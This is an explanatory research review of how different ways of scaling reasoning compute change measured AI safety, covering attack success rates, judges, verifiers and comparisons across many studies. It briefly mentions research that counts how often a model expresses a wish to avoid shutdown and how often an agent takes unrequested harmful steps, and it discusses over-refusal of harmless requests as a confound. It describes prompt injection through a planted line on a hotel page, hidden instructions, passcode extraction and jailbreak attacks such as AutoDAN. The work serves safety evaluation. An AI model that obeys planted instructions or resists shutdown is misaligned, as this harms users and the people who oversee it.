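# How the way reasoning compute is scaled changes measured safety effects

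## Ways to spend more compute on reasoning, and ways to measure safety

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The people who run such a model can make it reason more or less on each request, and researchers disagree about how more reasoning affects safety. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that many attacks on two OpenAI models succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. However, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made open models easier to attack if the attacker could read the reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), switching on reasoning in four open models did not change most decisions to refuse or comply.

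### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The US Declaration of Independence is 1,695 tokens long. A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so longer text takes more compute.

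A reasoning model generates its output in two stages. It first writes a chain of thought, drawing each reasoning token rₜ from p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ are the reasoning tokens so far. After T reasoning tokens, a special marker closes the chain, and the model draws its answer a from p(a | x, r₁, …, r_T). T is the realised length of the reasoning. Changing T or the tokens in the chain may change the answer.

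According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, a model generates anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers cannot see these tokens through the API, but they pay for them as output. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with tools such as a search engine or a terminal, it can also reason between tool calls, so its reasoning is spread over many stretches.

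None of this requires retraining. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each next token is, but T and the number of answers drawn from the model can change from one request to the next. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the effort controls that companies now offer as a way to adjust compute at answer time without changing the underlying model. This is convenient for safety research because researchers can test the same model against the same attack at several levels of compute, and any difference in the outcome cannot come from a difference in training. It can still come from which of several methods they used to raise the compute.

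### Four methods and one hotel page

Developers can scale reasoning compute sequentially or in parallel. In sequential scaling, the model produces a single, longer chain of thought, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, it produces several responses independently, and a rule then chooses among them or combines them. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, and a developer can use both at once.

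To see how the methods differ, suppose someone pastes the text of a hotel's web page into an assistant and asks whether the room price includes breakfast. The answer is in the second paragraph, but someone has planted an instruction near the bottom of the page for AI assistants to recommend the most expensive suite.

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced, controls the chain by editing it while the model writes. To cut the reasoning short, the experimenter's program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker at a fixed token count, and the model has to answer from whatever it has written by then. To make the reasoning longer, the program blocks that marker and adds a word such as "Wait", after which the model carries on. With a budget of 100 tokens the hotel assistant gets about 75 words of reasoning, perhaps enough to find the breakfast sentence and too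 few to consider the planted line. With a budget of 4,000 it may settle the breakfast question early and then go over the page again and again, planted line included. (An ordinary cap on output is a different thing. OpenAI warns that a response can hit such a cap in the middle of its reasoning and come back with no visible answer at all.)

An effort setting is a label, such as low, medium or high, that the user sends with the request. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it affects the visible text and tool calls as well as the reasoning. The user therefore controls only the requested compute, and the realised length depends on the model and the prompt. The hotel question is easy, so the assistant might write much the same short chain at high effort as at low. If it can browse, high effort might instead lead it to open the hotel's booking terms,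 where it would read more text, possibly including more planted text. Effort scales also vary between providers. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists seven effort values, which the institute has to map to only two or three for some providers.

Researchers can also study natural variation in length, without intervening. A model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt at the same setting gives chains of different lengths, and lengths vary even more across prompts. Researchers can collect these responses, sort them by length and compare the short ones with the long ones, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) does in one part. Suppose that the hotel assistant answers the question five times, and one chain is three times as long as the rest and ends by recommending the suite. The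 length did not necessarily cause the failure. The model may have focused on the planted line early in that run, and the line may have caused both the long chain and the bad answer. Because nobody set the length, the comparison is observational, and it risks treating length as the cause of a failure when something else caused both.

Parallel sampling draws N separate responses to the same prompt, without changing the length of each reasoning chain, and then selects one. For sums and quizzes, the selection rule can be very simple. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the example of returning the most common final answer. Open-ended responses rarely match exactly, so safety work tends to use a safety verifier, a separate model or classifier that scores each response. Returning the highest-scoring response is called best-of-N sampling, which *Saffron-1* (2025)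 treats as the most basic method of this kind.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes a common variant with two scores. The system discards every response with a safety score below a threshold, ranks the rest by a second score for quality, and returns the best. If no response passes, it returns nothing. For the hotel question, the assistant might produce eight answers, one of which pushes the suite. A good verifier gives that answer a low safety score, so the user never sees it. A poor verifier may let it through, and the quality score could well rank an enthusiastic paragraph about the suite above a plain "yes, it does". A study of this method therefore measures the safety of the model and the verifier together.

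### What counts as safe

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is calculated. Researchers start with n harmful requests and an attack, which may reword the requests or add text to them. A judge then marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model. In the simplest case, with one response per request, the rate is the sum of the marks divided by n. Some researchers instead report the remainder and call it robustness, so an attack success rate of 30% is a robustness of 70%.

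The attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. If an attack works with probability p on a single try, the chance that at least one of K independent tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of p = 1% and K = 392, where the chance is 98%. A one-try rate from one study is therefore not directly comparable to a best-of-392 rate from another.

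Repeated sampling can make an unsafe response more or less likely, depending on how the final response is chosen. If a model gives four independent responses, each with a 10% chance of being unsafe, an attacker who can keep the worst one gets an unsafe response about 34% of the time. A perfect verifier that keeps the safest one lets an unsafe response through only when all four are unsafe, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The second figure is a best case, because real verifiers make mistakes and four responses from one model to the same prompt may all be unsafe more often than they would be if they were independent.

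Judges make mistakes as well. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, then the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). For example, if a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, a true rate of 2% gives a measured rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are errors by the judge. These errors can also distort comparisons across levels of compute. If longer reasoning makes the final answers wordier or more hedged, the judge's error rates may shift, which can change the measured rate even when the true rate is the same.

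Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a criterion for what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model did what was requested from whether the output could cause harm. In the paper's example, a model answers a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts a successful attack, but a human reader may decide that the headline couldn't harm anyone.

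This problem is worst for refusal of harmful requests. Here the user is the attacker and asks for something the model should decline, such as instructions for a crime. The score is the share of these requests that the model refuses. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Ri and colleagues pair the attack success rate with an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. If a method lowers the attack success rate but raises the over-refusal rate by as much, it has only made the model more cautious.

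In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read, like the line on the hotel page, and hopes the model will follow it instead of the user's request. The usual score is the share of planted instructions that the model ignores. Researchers can often check this mechanically, for instance by planting an instruction to print a particular word and searching the output for it. Zaremba and colleagues call such tasks unambiguous, in contrast to harmful requests, where human graders often disagree. Injections can do more harm when the model is an agent, because it can then act on the planted instruction, for example by sending an email.

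One safety measure is whether a model keeps a secret that a developer has put in the prompt, such as an access key or confidential instructions, when a user tries to persuade the model to reveal it. Wu and colleagues count a leak only if the exact secret phrase appears. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but a broad hint or a close paraphrase counts as safe.

Some misbehaviour involves no attacker, so researchers look at what the model does by itself. They may count how often it expresses a wish to avoid being switched off, one of the traits that Gema and colleagues examined, or how often an agent takes a harmful step that nobody asked for. Because there is no attack, they measure the share of answers or runs that show the behaviour instead of an attack success rate. This share depends a good deal on how the researchers phrase the question or build the scenario.

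The methods differ in how much they leave to the model and in which of these outcomes researchers usually attach to them:

| Method | What the experimenter sets | What remains up to the model | What researchers usually score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | The number of reasoning tokens | What the chain contains, and the answer | Final answers to harmful requests, planted instructions and attempts to extract a secret; sometimes the reasoning text |
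| Effort setting | A level such as low or high | Realised length, content and, for agents, the number of tool calls | Attack success rate, on final answers or on an agent's actions |
| Natural variation in length | Only the prompt and one fixed setting | Realised length, content and answer | Errors or misbehaviour in short runs compared with long runs |
| Parallel sampling with a safety verifier | The number of responses and the choice of verifier | Length and content of each response | Safety of the one response that the system returns |

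## Longer reasoning on request and longer reasoning by chance

A developer who runs the same attacks on a model at low and high effort can look for an effect of longer reasoning on safety in two ways. One is to compare attack success rates between the two settings. The other is to compare runs with long and short reasoning chains at a single setting. Attacks may succeed less often at high effort than at low effort, but more often in long chains than in short ones at the same setting. Longer reasoning would then look protective in the first comparison and harmful in the second.

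The first question is about requested compute. The developer chose the settings and used the same prompts at each, so a difference between the settings cannot come from the prompts. In the notation of causal inference, this question compares P(success | do(E = high)) with P(success | do(E = low)), where "do" means that the developer set the effort E. The second question is about the realised length L, which nobody chose. It compares P(success | L long) with P(success | L short) at one value of E.

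### One cause with two effects

Suppose the line planted on the hotel page has a crude version and a crafty one. The crude version tells AI assistants to recommend the suite, and the assistant dismisses it in one sentence of reasoning. The crafty version looks like the hotel's own correction to its price list. The assistant may reason for a long time about whether that line is really part of the page, and it is also more likely to recommend the suite.

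The difficulty of a prompt affects both the length of the reasoning chain and the success of an attack. The effort setting also affects length. Length may itself affect attack success, and this is the effect that matters for safety. Even if length has no such effect, long chains and successful attacks would occur together, because hard prompts cause both. If longer reasoning does protect the model, the effect of difficulty can be large enough to hide that protection.

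"Difficulty" has to mean difficulty for the model in question. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, which gave them an exact measure of how hard each maze was. Chain length roughly followed difficulty on mazes like those in the training data, but not on mazes of a very different design. On open grids with no walls, the easiest case, the model solved only 5 of 100 and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. A maze solver is very different from a commercial assistant, but the result suggests that unfamiliar prompts, as well as hard ones, can produce long chains. This matters for attacks, which often consist of very odd text.

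### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 attack prompts, of which 800 are easy for the model to resist and 200 are hard. The chain lengths below are invented, but the example works with any lengths as long as hard prompts get longer chains than easy ones at both settings.

| Effort setting | Prompts | Typical chain | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 easy | 300 tokens | 32 | 4% |
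| Low | 200 hard | 1,200 tokens | 80 | 40% |
| High | 800 easy | 1,000 tokens | 16 | 2% |
| High | 200 hard | 4,000 tokens | 40 | 20% |

At low effort, 112 of the 1,000 attacks succeed (11.2%), and at high effort, 56 succeed (5.6%). High effort halves the attack success rate on easy prompts, on hard prompts and overall.

Suppose that a second researcher sees only the logs from high effort, with no labels for difficulty, and sorts them by length. The long chains end in a successful attack ten times as often as the short ones, 20% against 2%. The logs from low effort show the same tenfold gap, 40% against 4%. The gap remains when the two sets of logs are pooled. Of the 1,600 chains of up to 1,000 tokens, 48 end in a successful attack (3%), and of the 400 longer chains, 120 do (30%). If the researcher concluded that long reasoning was dangerous and persuaded the developer to go back to low effort,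 the number of successful attacks would double.

The example is extreme because length separates easy prompts from hard ones perfectly. In real logs the groups overlap, so the gap would be smaller. Confounding from difficulty can also hide the protective effect of length. If the two are about equally strong, the logs will show no relation between length and safety.

### The longest 5% of runs

Safety data published by Zaremba and colleagues in January 2025 show something like this pattern. Their two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, mostly resisted attacks better at higher requested levels of reasoning compute. Within each level, the researchers also compared the 5% of instances on which the model spent the most compute with instances near the median. At every level except the lowest, however, attacks succeeded more often in the top 5%.

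They attribute this to the model sometimes getting trapped in unproductive thinking loops, which they call "nerd sniping". They conclude that extra compute improves robustness on average but not in every instance ("pointwise"). An attacker might be able to cause such loops on purpose.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot distinguish it from two others. First, the instances in the top 5% are different from those near the median, so they may have been harder, as in the worked example. Second, the attack may have lengthened the chain. Zaremba and colleagues report that their automated attacker sometimes found ways to distract the model, which could then use an abnormally large amount of compute. In those cases the attack text caused both the long chain and the failure. Running each instance many times and comparing its long runs with its short ones would at least rule out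 differences between instances.

Research on mathematics problems gives some support to the loop explanation. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 chains from one small model, 32 for each of 30 competition problems. Accuracy fell sharply as chains got longer, but among chains of similar length, the wrong ones still contained more unproductive self-reflection than the right ones. So looping is not just a matter of length, although the study doesn't show whether it causes attacks to succeed.

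Other safety researchers have also sorted runs by length, with mixed results. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found that harmful answers came with longer reasoning than safe ones, but pooled the runs across different prompts and attacks. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark of hidden instructions that make a model reason harmfully but give an innocent-looking answer, includes a more careful analysis. Across its seven models, those with longer average chains were easier to attack. But when the benchmark's developers split each model's attempts into fifths by chain length, they found no consistent trend. They conclude that the difference between models probably comes from something else, such as capability, that affects both length and vulnerability.

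This does not contradict the top-5% result. The longest fifth contains four times as many runs as the longest twentieth, so a problem confined to a few extreme runs could go undetected there. A flat trend also does not prove that length has no effect, because difficulty can cancel a benefit of length as well as exaggerate a harm.

### Holding the plan fixed

The clearest demonstration that such a correlation can mislead comes from mathematics problems. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. From each model's runs, they picked pairs of chains that followed the same reasoning plan, with one chain at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A separate language model read the chains with the numbers masked and judged whether the plans matched.

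For Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, longer chains tended to be less accurate (raw correlation −0.252), but among chains with the same plan the correlation was about zero. The result was similar across 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. On average, the longer chain in a pair was 0.5 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 points to almost exactly zero. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the longer chain was 1.9 points more accurate. Wang and Reid repeated the matching with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and both differences kept their direction, at −0.7 and +3.2 points.

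In the extra tokens, restatement and elaboration were no more common in pairs where the longer chain won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common in pairs where the longer chain won, though less consistently outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The content of the extra reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

These results concern accuracy, so applying them to safety takes care. Suppose the hotel assistant first accepts the planted line, then 600 tokens later identifies it as coming from the web page, not the user, and drops it. If higher effort protects models mainly by giving them time to change plans like this, a same-plan comparison would leave out the runs in which the protection worked. The study is therefore good evidence that spelling out a given plan at greater length does little for accuracy, but it is no evidence that asking for more reasoning is useless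 against attacks.

The closest safety evidence also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, but it is correlational. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of each chain that was about safety. This share was significantly higher when the model refused a harmful request than when the attack succeeded, and it shrank as the attacks became more complex. *BiasTrace* (2026) studied socially biased answers from Qwen3 models and labelled chains that showed excessive deliberation. Those chains averaged 885 tokens, against 378 for the rest. In a regression that included both factors, the label predicted biased answers (an odds ratio of 2.47, where 1 would mean no relation), and so did the logarithm of length (4.09), so length had some predictive power that the label did not explain. Hard or loaded questions could still have led to both the long, excessive deliberation and the biased answers.

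### Same prompt, different luck

Comparing repeated runs of the same prompt holds prompt difficulty constant. If difficulty fully explained the link between reasoning length and failure, that link should disappear in this comparison.

In mathematics and science, longer reasoning usually isn't more accurate than shorter reasoning on the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 chains per question from each of ten models and subtracted each question's averages before correlating length with correctness. Shorter chains were still more accurate for most of the models. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also measured length relative to other runs of the same question, but found that the shortest runs weren't always the most accurate. On questions the model could solve only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly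 below the average length of a correct run, and lower for runs that were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

Repeating a prompt holds difficulty fixed but not luck, which varies from run to run. One run may make a mistake in its first few sentences that another avoids. The run with the mistake is then more likely to fail, and it may also grow longer as the model tries to recover. Early luck therefore has the same place in the diagram as difficulty, with one arrow to length and one to failure.

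Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, tested this on two small models with 128 runs per problem. Even among runs on the same problem, longer ones were less accurate, and in the examples the researchers read, they typically traced the extra length to a serious early mistake. They then cut wrong runs down to the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and had the model generate new continuations. For most wrong runs, continuing from just the first 20% made the model much less accurate than starting from scratch.

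Feng and colleagues also took runs that had ended in a wrong answer, cut out an abandoned line of reasoning, and had the model continue from there. Removing the first abandoned attempt raised accuracy from 20.9% to 29.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 28.1% to 36.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Removing the last one raised it by 11 to 14 points. Because the experimenters made the change themselves, this is evidence that the failed attempt lowered accuracy even after the model had abandoned it. But they edited only runs that had gone wrong, so the figures probably overstate the usual effect of an abandoned attempt.

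Chance also affects whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five reasoning chains for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers from each chain. On some requests, the same model refused after one chain and complied after another, while answers that followed the same chain nearly always agreed. For 32 such requests per model, they restarted the reasoning after each sentence to see when the outcome was settled. In a small DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the first sentence was often enough to settle it, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

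Sorting refusal runs by length has a further problem, because the decision to comply or refuse may itself cause the difference in length. Once a chain has turned towards compliance, the model may go on to plan its answer, whereas a refusal needs little planning. Long chains would then correlate with harmful answers even if the extra reasoning did nothing to cause them.

Researchers can reduce the effect of early luck by starting several runs from the same opening, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, and then varying how much further each one goes. They can also compare the two kinds of length directly. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", caps the reasoning at set budgets, sorts eight uncapped runs of each item by length, and plots both against the number of tokens the model actually wrote. It excludes effort levels from this comparison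 because in GPT-OSS they also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, and so can affect behaviour by a route other than length.

One such comparison is evidence that confounding does not explain the whole pattern. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared naturally long runs of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model with runs lengthened by budget forcing. At 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 54.2% for the natural runs and 53.8% for the forced ones. At 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, it was 47.3% and 48.2%. If long natural runs did badly only because of hard problems or early mistakes, forced runs of the same length should have done better, provided that both groups contained equally hard problems.

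## Cutting reasoning short or forcing it to continue

Unlike effort settings, budget forcing lets researchers directly control the length of a reasoning chain. But the safety studies that shorten or lengthen the chain disagree. Wu and colleagues found that open models resisted some attacks better with larger reasoning budgets, while other researchers found that models derived from DeepSeek-R1 were safest when they did not reason at all.

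### The algorithm

Muennighoff and colleagues published budget forcing in January 2025. They wanted the simplest method that would reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's o1, which became more accurate with more compute at answer time. They fine-tuned an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked reasoning chains and then controlled its reasoning with a short program. In the version that Wu and colleagues later used for safety tests, the program takes a prompt and a budget of B reasoning tokens:

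1. The model writes reasoning tokens one at a time, and the program counts them.
2. If the count reaches B, the program adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:", and the model writes its answer.
3. If the model produces the end-of-reasoning marker before the count reaches B, the program discards the marker, adds "Wait," and goes back to step 1.

Muennighoff and colleagues used steps 2 and 3 separately, one to set a maximum length and the other to set a minimum. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. The program adds "Wait", and the model recounts and gets three. Forced continuation raised accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains flattened out after the program blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could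 send the model into repetitive loops.

Most of the evidence here comes from open models, many of them small, because their reasoning chains are easy to edit, while editing is usually impossible with commercial models whose providers hide the reasoning.

### Two interventions and a switch

Suppose a chain would end by itself after L tokens. If B is smaller than L, the program cuts the chain off, and the model answers without the rest of its reasoning. If B is larger than L, the program forces the chain to continue by adding a word that the model did not generate.

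The length L at which a chain would finish on its own varies from run to run, so a single budget usually truncates some chains and extends others. If F(B) is the share of chains that would finish within B tokens, the program truncates a share 1 − F(B) and extends nearly all the rest. A budget of 100 tokens truncates almost every chain, while a budget of 16,000 mostly extends them, at least on short tasks. A graph of safety against budget can therefore show the effect of truncation at low budgets and of forced continuation at high ones, even though its axis is labeled only with the budget.

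Cutting reasoning short and forcing it to continue have different effects on accuracy. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the scaling in such experiments to truncation, which lowers accuracy at small budgets by stopping the model early. Adding "Wait" to make the model continue sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports something similar for a newer model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4,000-token budget. With a total allowance of 64,000 tokens, forced continuation added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens per response on mathematics, science and coding tests, but accuracy had already levelled off at 16,000 tokens for mathematics and science and at 32,000 for coding. A curve that rises with the budget may therefore show only that stopping a model early reduces its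 accuracy.

Researchers can also switch reasoning off, which differs from setting the budget to zero because some models, such as the Qwen3 series, have a separate mode for answering directly. A model in that mode can still work through a problem in its visible answer. When Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems with reasoning off, it wrote 152 tokens on average and solved 93.1% of the problems. An answer of that length has room for working, so switching reasoning off may move some of it into the answer instead of removing it.

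The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models have no mode that turns reasoning off, so researchers either insert an empty reasoning section before the answer or compare the model with one that never reasons. Cutting the reasoning from ten tokens to none can matter more than cutting it from a thousand to ten. In the small R1-Distill model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the first sentence of the chain was often enough to settle whether the model would refuse, and a ten-token chain still contains the beginning of that sentence, perhaps "Okay, so the user wants me to".

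### Larger budgets and final answers

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. To test prompt injection, they used 500 prompts, each with a task, a text to work on and an unrelated instruction hidden in that text. In one example, the task is to explain a US law on corporate accounting, but the passage about the law ends by asking what books are mainly made of, so a model that answers "paper" has followed the hidden instruction.

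QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen series, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. On 570 attempts to extract a secret passcode from the prompt, its resistance rose from around 60% to 80%. The other models generally improved on injection, and most improved on extraction. Refusal of harmful requests hardly moved. On 450 requests in 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every budget, and the other models fluctuated only slightly. (All these scores concern the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text or tool calls instead, larger budgets made the models less robust.)

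The researchers attribute the improvement to the prompts stating the rule the model had to follow. The injection prompts told the model to take instructions only from the task and never from the data. The extraction prompts ranked the developer's message above the user's and told the model not to reveal passwords. A longer chain gives the model more chance to notice and apply such a rule. The researchers sent harmful requests alone, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training about refusing. They also suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, which would limit how much further reasoning can help.

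Both explanations are plausible, but Wu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate them because every injection and extraction prompt included a rule and no harmful request did.

QwQ-32B would rarely stop by itself after 100 tokens, the low end of the range. The rise from 35% to 75% is therefore good evidence that stopping the model almost immediately makes it easier to hijack, but weaker evidence that reasoning beyond its natural length protects it, because much of the rise could come from letting the model finish its reasoning.

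### R1 models with less and less reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They limited the reasoning of three R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to at most 1,024 tokens, then gradually lowered the limit to single digits and finally switched reasoning off. They used StrongReject, which contains about 310 direct harmful requests, and a 250-prompt sample of WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests that a language model has disguised with tactics from real conversations.

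On StrongReject, the attack success rate fell fairly steadily as the reasoning chain got shorter and was lowest with reasoning off. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only at extremely short lengths or with reasoning off. Longer chains were therefore less safe, although the paper's account of this experiment opens by describing a positive correlation between chain length and safety. That wording is backwards, since the rest of the same paragraph describes attacks succeeding more often with longer chains, and the separate figures for reasoning on and off show the same pattern. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching reasoning off cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 0.5% on StrongReject and from 66.8% to 14.5% on WildJailbreak. It also cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 56.7% to 21.1%.

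GPT-4o-mini judged the on/off comparison. When Chen and colleagues checked four candidate judges against the judges' majority vote, about 23% of the successes that GPT-4o-mini reported contradicted the majority. For the 8-billion-parameter model on StrongReject, the attack success rate with reasoning on was 32.3% in this comparison and 52.9% in the main experiment, which used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. That 20-point gap is large, but every drop from reasoning on to reasoning off was larger.

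Jiang, Xu and colleagues had tested the same family in *SafeChain* (February 2025) and had also tried lengthening the chain. For no reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section. For short reasoning, they began the chain with a stock sentence saying the model could answer without thinking much. For extended reasoning, they blocked the end-of-reasoning marker, sometimes adding "Wait", until they had blocked it ten times or the chain had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of responses they scored as safe, first on StrongReject and then on WildJailbreak.

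| R1-Distill model | Default | No reasoning | Short | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| 14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| 32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
| 70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

Safety was highest with no reasoning, lowest at the default length, which the model chose for itself, and somewhat higher again when the program forced the model to continue, so it did not simply fall with length in these models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with an empty chain the model relies on its "instinct" to refuse, and that a very long chain gives it time to reconsider. In their example, an 8-billion-parameter model begins to consider a dangerous request, the program makes it continue several times, and it finally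 refuses.

Responses with an empty chain score as safer partly because Jiang and colleagues scored the reasoning and the answer together, and an empty chain cannot contain anything harmful. When they scored the two parts separately for the default setting, 22.4% of StrongReject responses had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer, while 36.5% had an unsafe answer. With no reasoning, only 0.3% of responses from the four models above were unsafe, so most of the improvement must be in the answers.

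Yang's August 2025 comparison shows the same trend, with smaller differences. Only six of its nine models ran with reasoning both on and off: four Qwen3 models and the commercial models Doubao and Qwen-Plus. On the AdvBench benchmark, turning reasoning on raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for disguising harmful requests, from 22.9% to 40.2% against Qwen3-8B. In some cases, though, reasoning lowered the attack success rate. It fell from 75.6% to 55.2% for Qwen3-1.7B against one attack, and from 38.3% to 29.2% for Qwen-Plus against AutoDAN.

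The remaining comparisons set a reasoning model against a different model, such as an R1-Distill model against Meta's Llama 3. The two models differ in training as well as reasoning, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of compute at answer time. Oddly, the AutoDAN figures for the four Qwen3 models are almost identical across Yang's two benchmarks, even though the benchmarks contain different requests, so it would be unwise to count them as two results.

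None of these three papers reports how often the models refused harmless requests with reasoning off, so some of the gain may be over-refusal. The large gap in the R1-Distill models also does not appear in every model. Ri and colleagues found that switching on reasoning left most refusal decisions unchanged in four open models.

### Which differences in design matter

| Study | Models | Change to the reasoning | What scored harmful requests |
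|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 12 open models, some of them R1-Distill | Budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, with "Final Answer:" at the cut | GPT-4o-mini |
| Chen and colleagues | Three R1-Distill models | Limit from 1,024 tokens to single digits, then off | GPT-4o-mini, for on against off |
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-Distill models from 1.5B to 70B | Empty, one stock sentence, or forced continuation | Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, on reasoning and answer together |
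| Yang | Six models with a switch, plus pairs of different models | On or off | Unanimous vote of three language models |

Much of the apparent conflict between Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues comes from comparing different attacks. The improvements Wu and colleagues found with larger budgets were in prompt injection and secret extraction, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Wu and colleagues ran the same models at the same budgets on all three tasks, and the type of attack made a large difference.

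The two studies overlap only on harmful requests, where Wu and colleagues found little change and Chen and colleagues found a drop. The range of lengths tested can explain part of this difference. Wu and colleagues never went below 100 tokens. On WildJailbreak, Chen and colleagues also found little change between 32 and 1,024 tokens, and the big drop came below 32 tokens, so the two results are consistent on these prompts.

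The StrongReject results are harder to reconcile, because the attack success rate was already falling within the range that both studies covered. The choice of requests is a more plausible explanation than the choice of models, since both studies tested the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Jiang and colleagues also tested that model, varying the requests while keeping the method fixed, and found that forced continuation added 30 points on StrongReject and 3 on WildJailbreak. Wu and colleagues used a third set of requests, SORRY-Bench, and none of these studies ran all three sets under one budget scheme.

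The method of cutting off reasoning could also affect measured safety. Adding "Final Answer:" prompts the model to answer, which might make a refusal less likely than a bare end marker would. Chen and colleagues report their token limits but not what text, if any, they used to close the chain. None of the four studies compared different cutting methods at the same reasoning length.

Yang provides indirect evidence that stating the rule helps a reasoning model against harmful requests. With reasoning on, adding a request for a safe answer to the harmful prompts lowered AutoDAN's attack success rate against Qwen3-8B on AdvBench from 40.2% to 21.5%. Inserting a sentence into the reasoning in which the model commits to checking whether the input is safe, and to refusing if it isn't, lowered the rate to zero. These results support part of Wu and colleagues' explanation, but they don't show that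 the rule helps more when the model reasons for longer. Testing that would require varying the rule and the reasoning budget together.

### When forcing spoils a good answer

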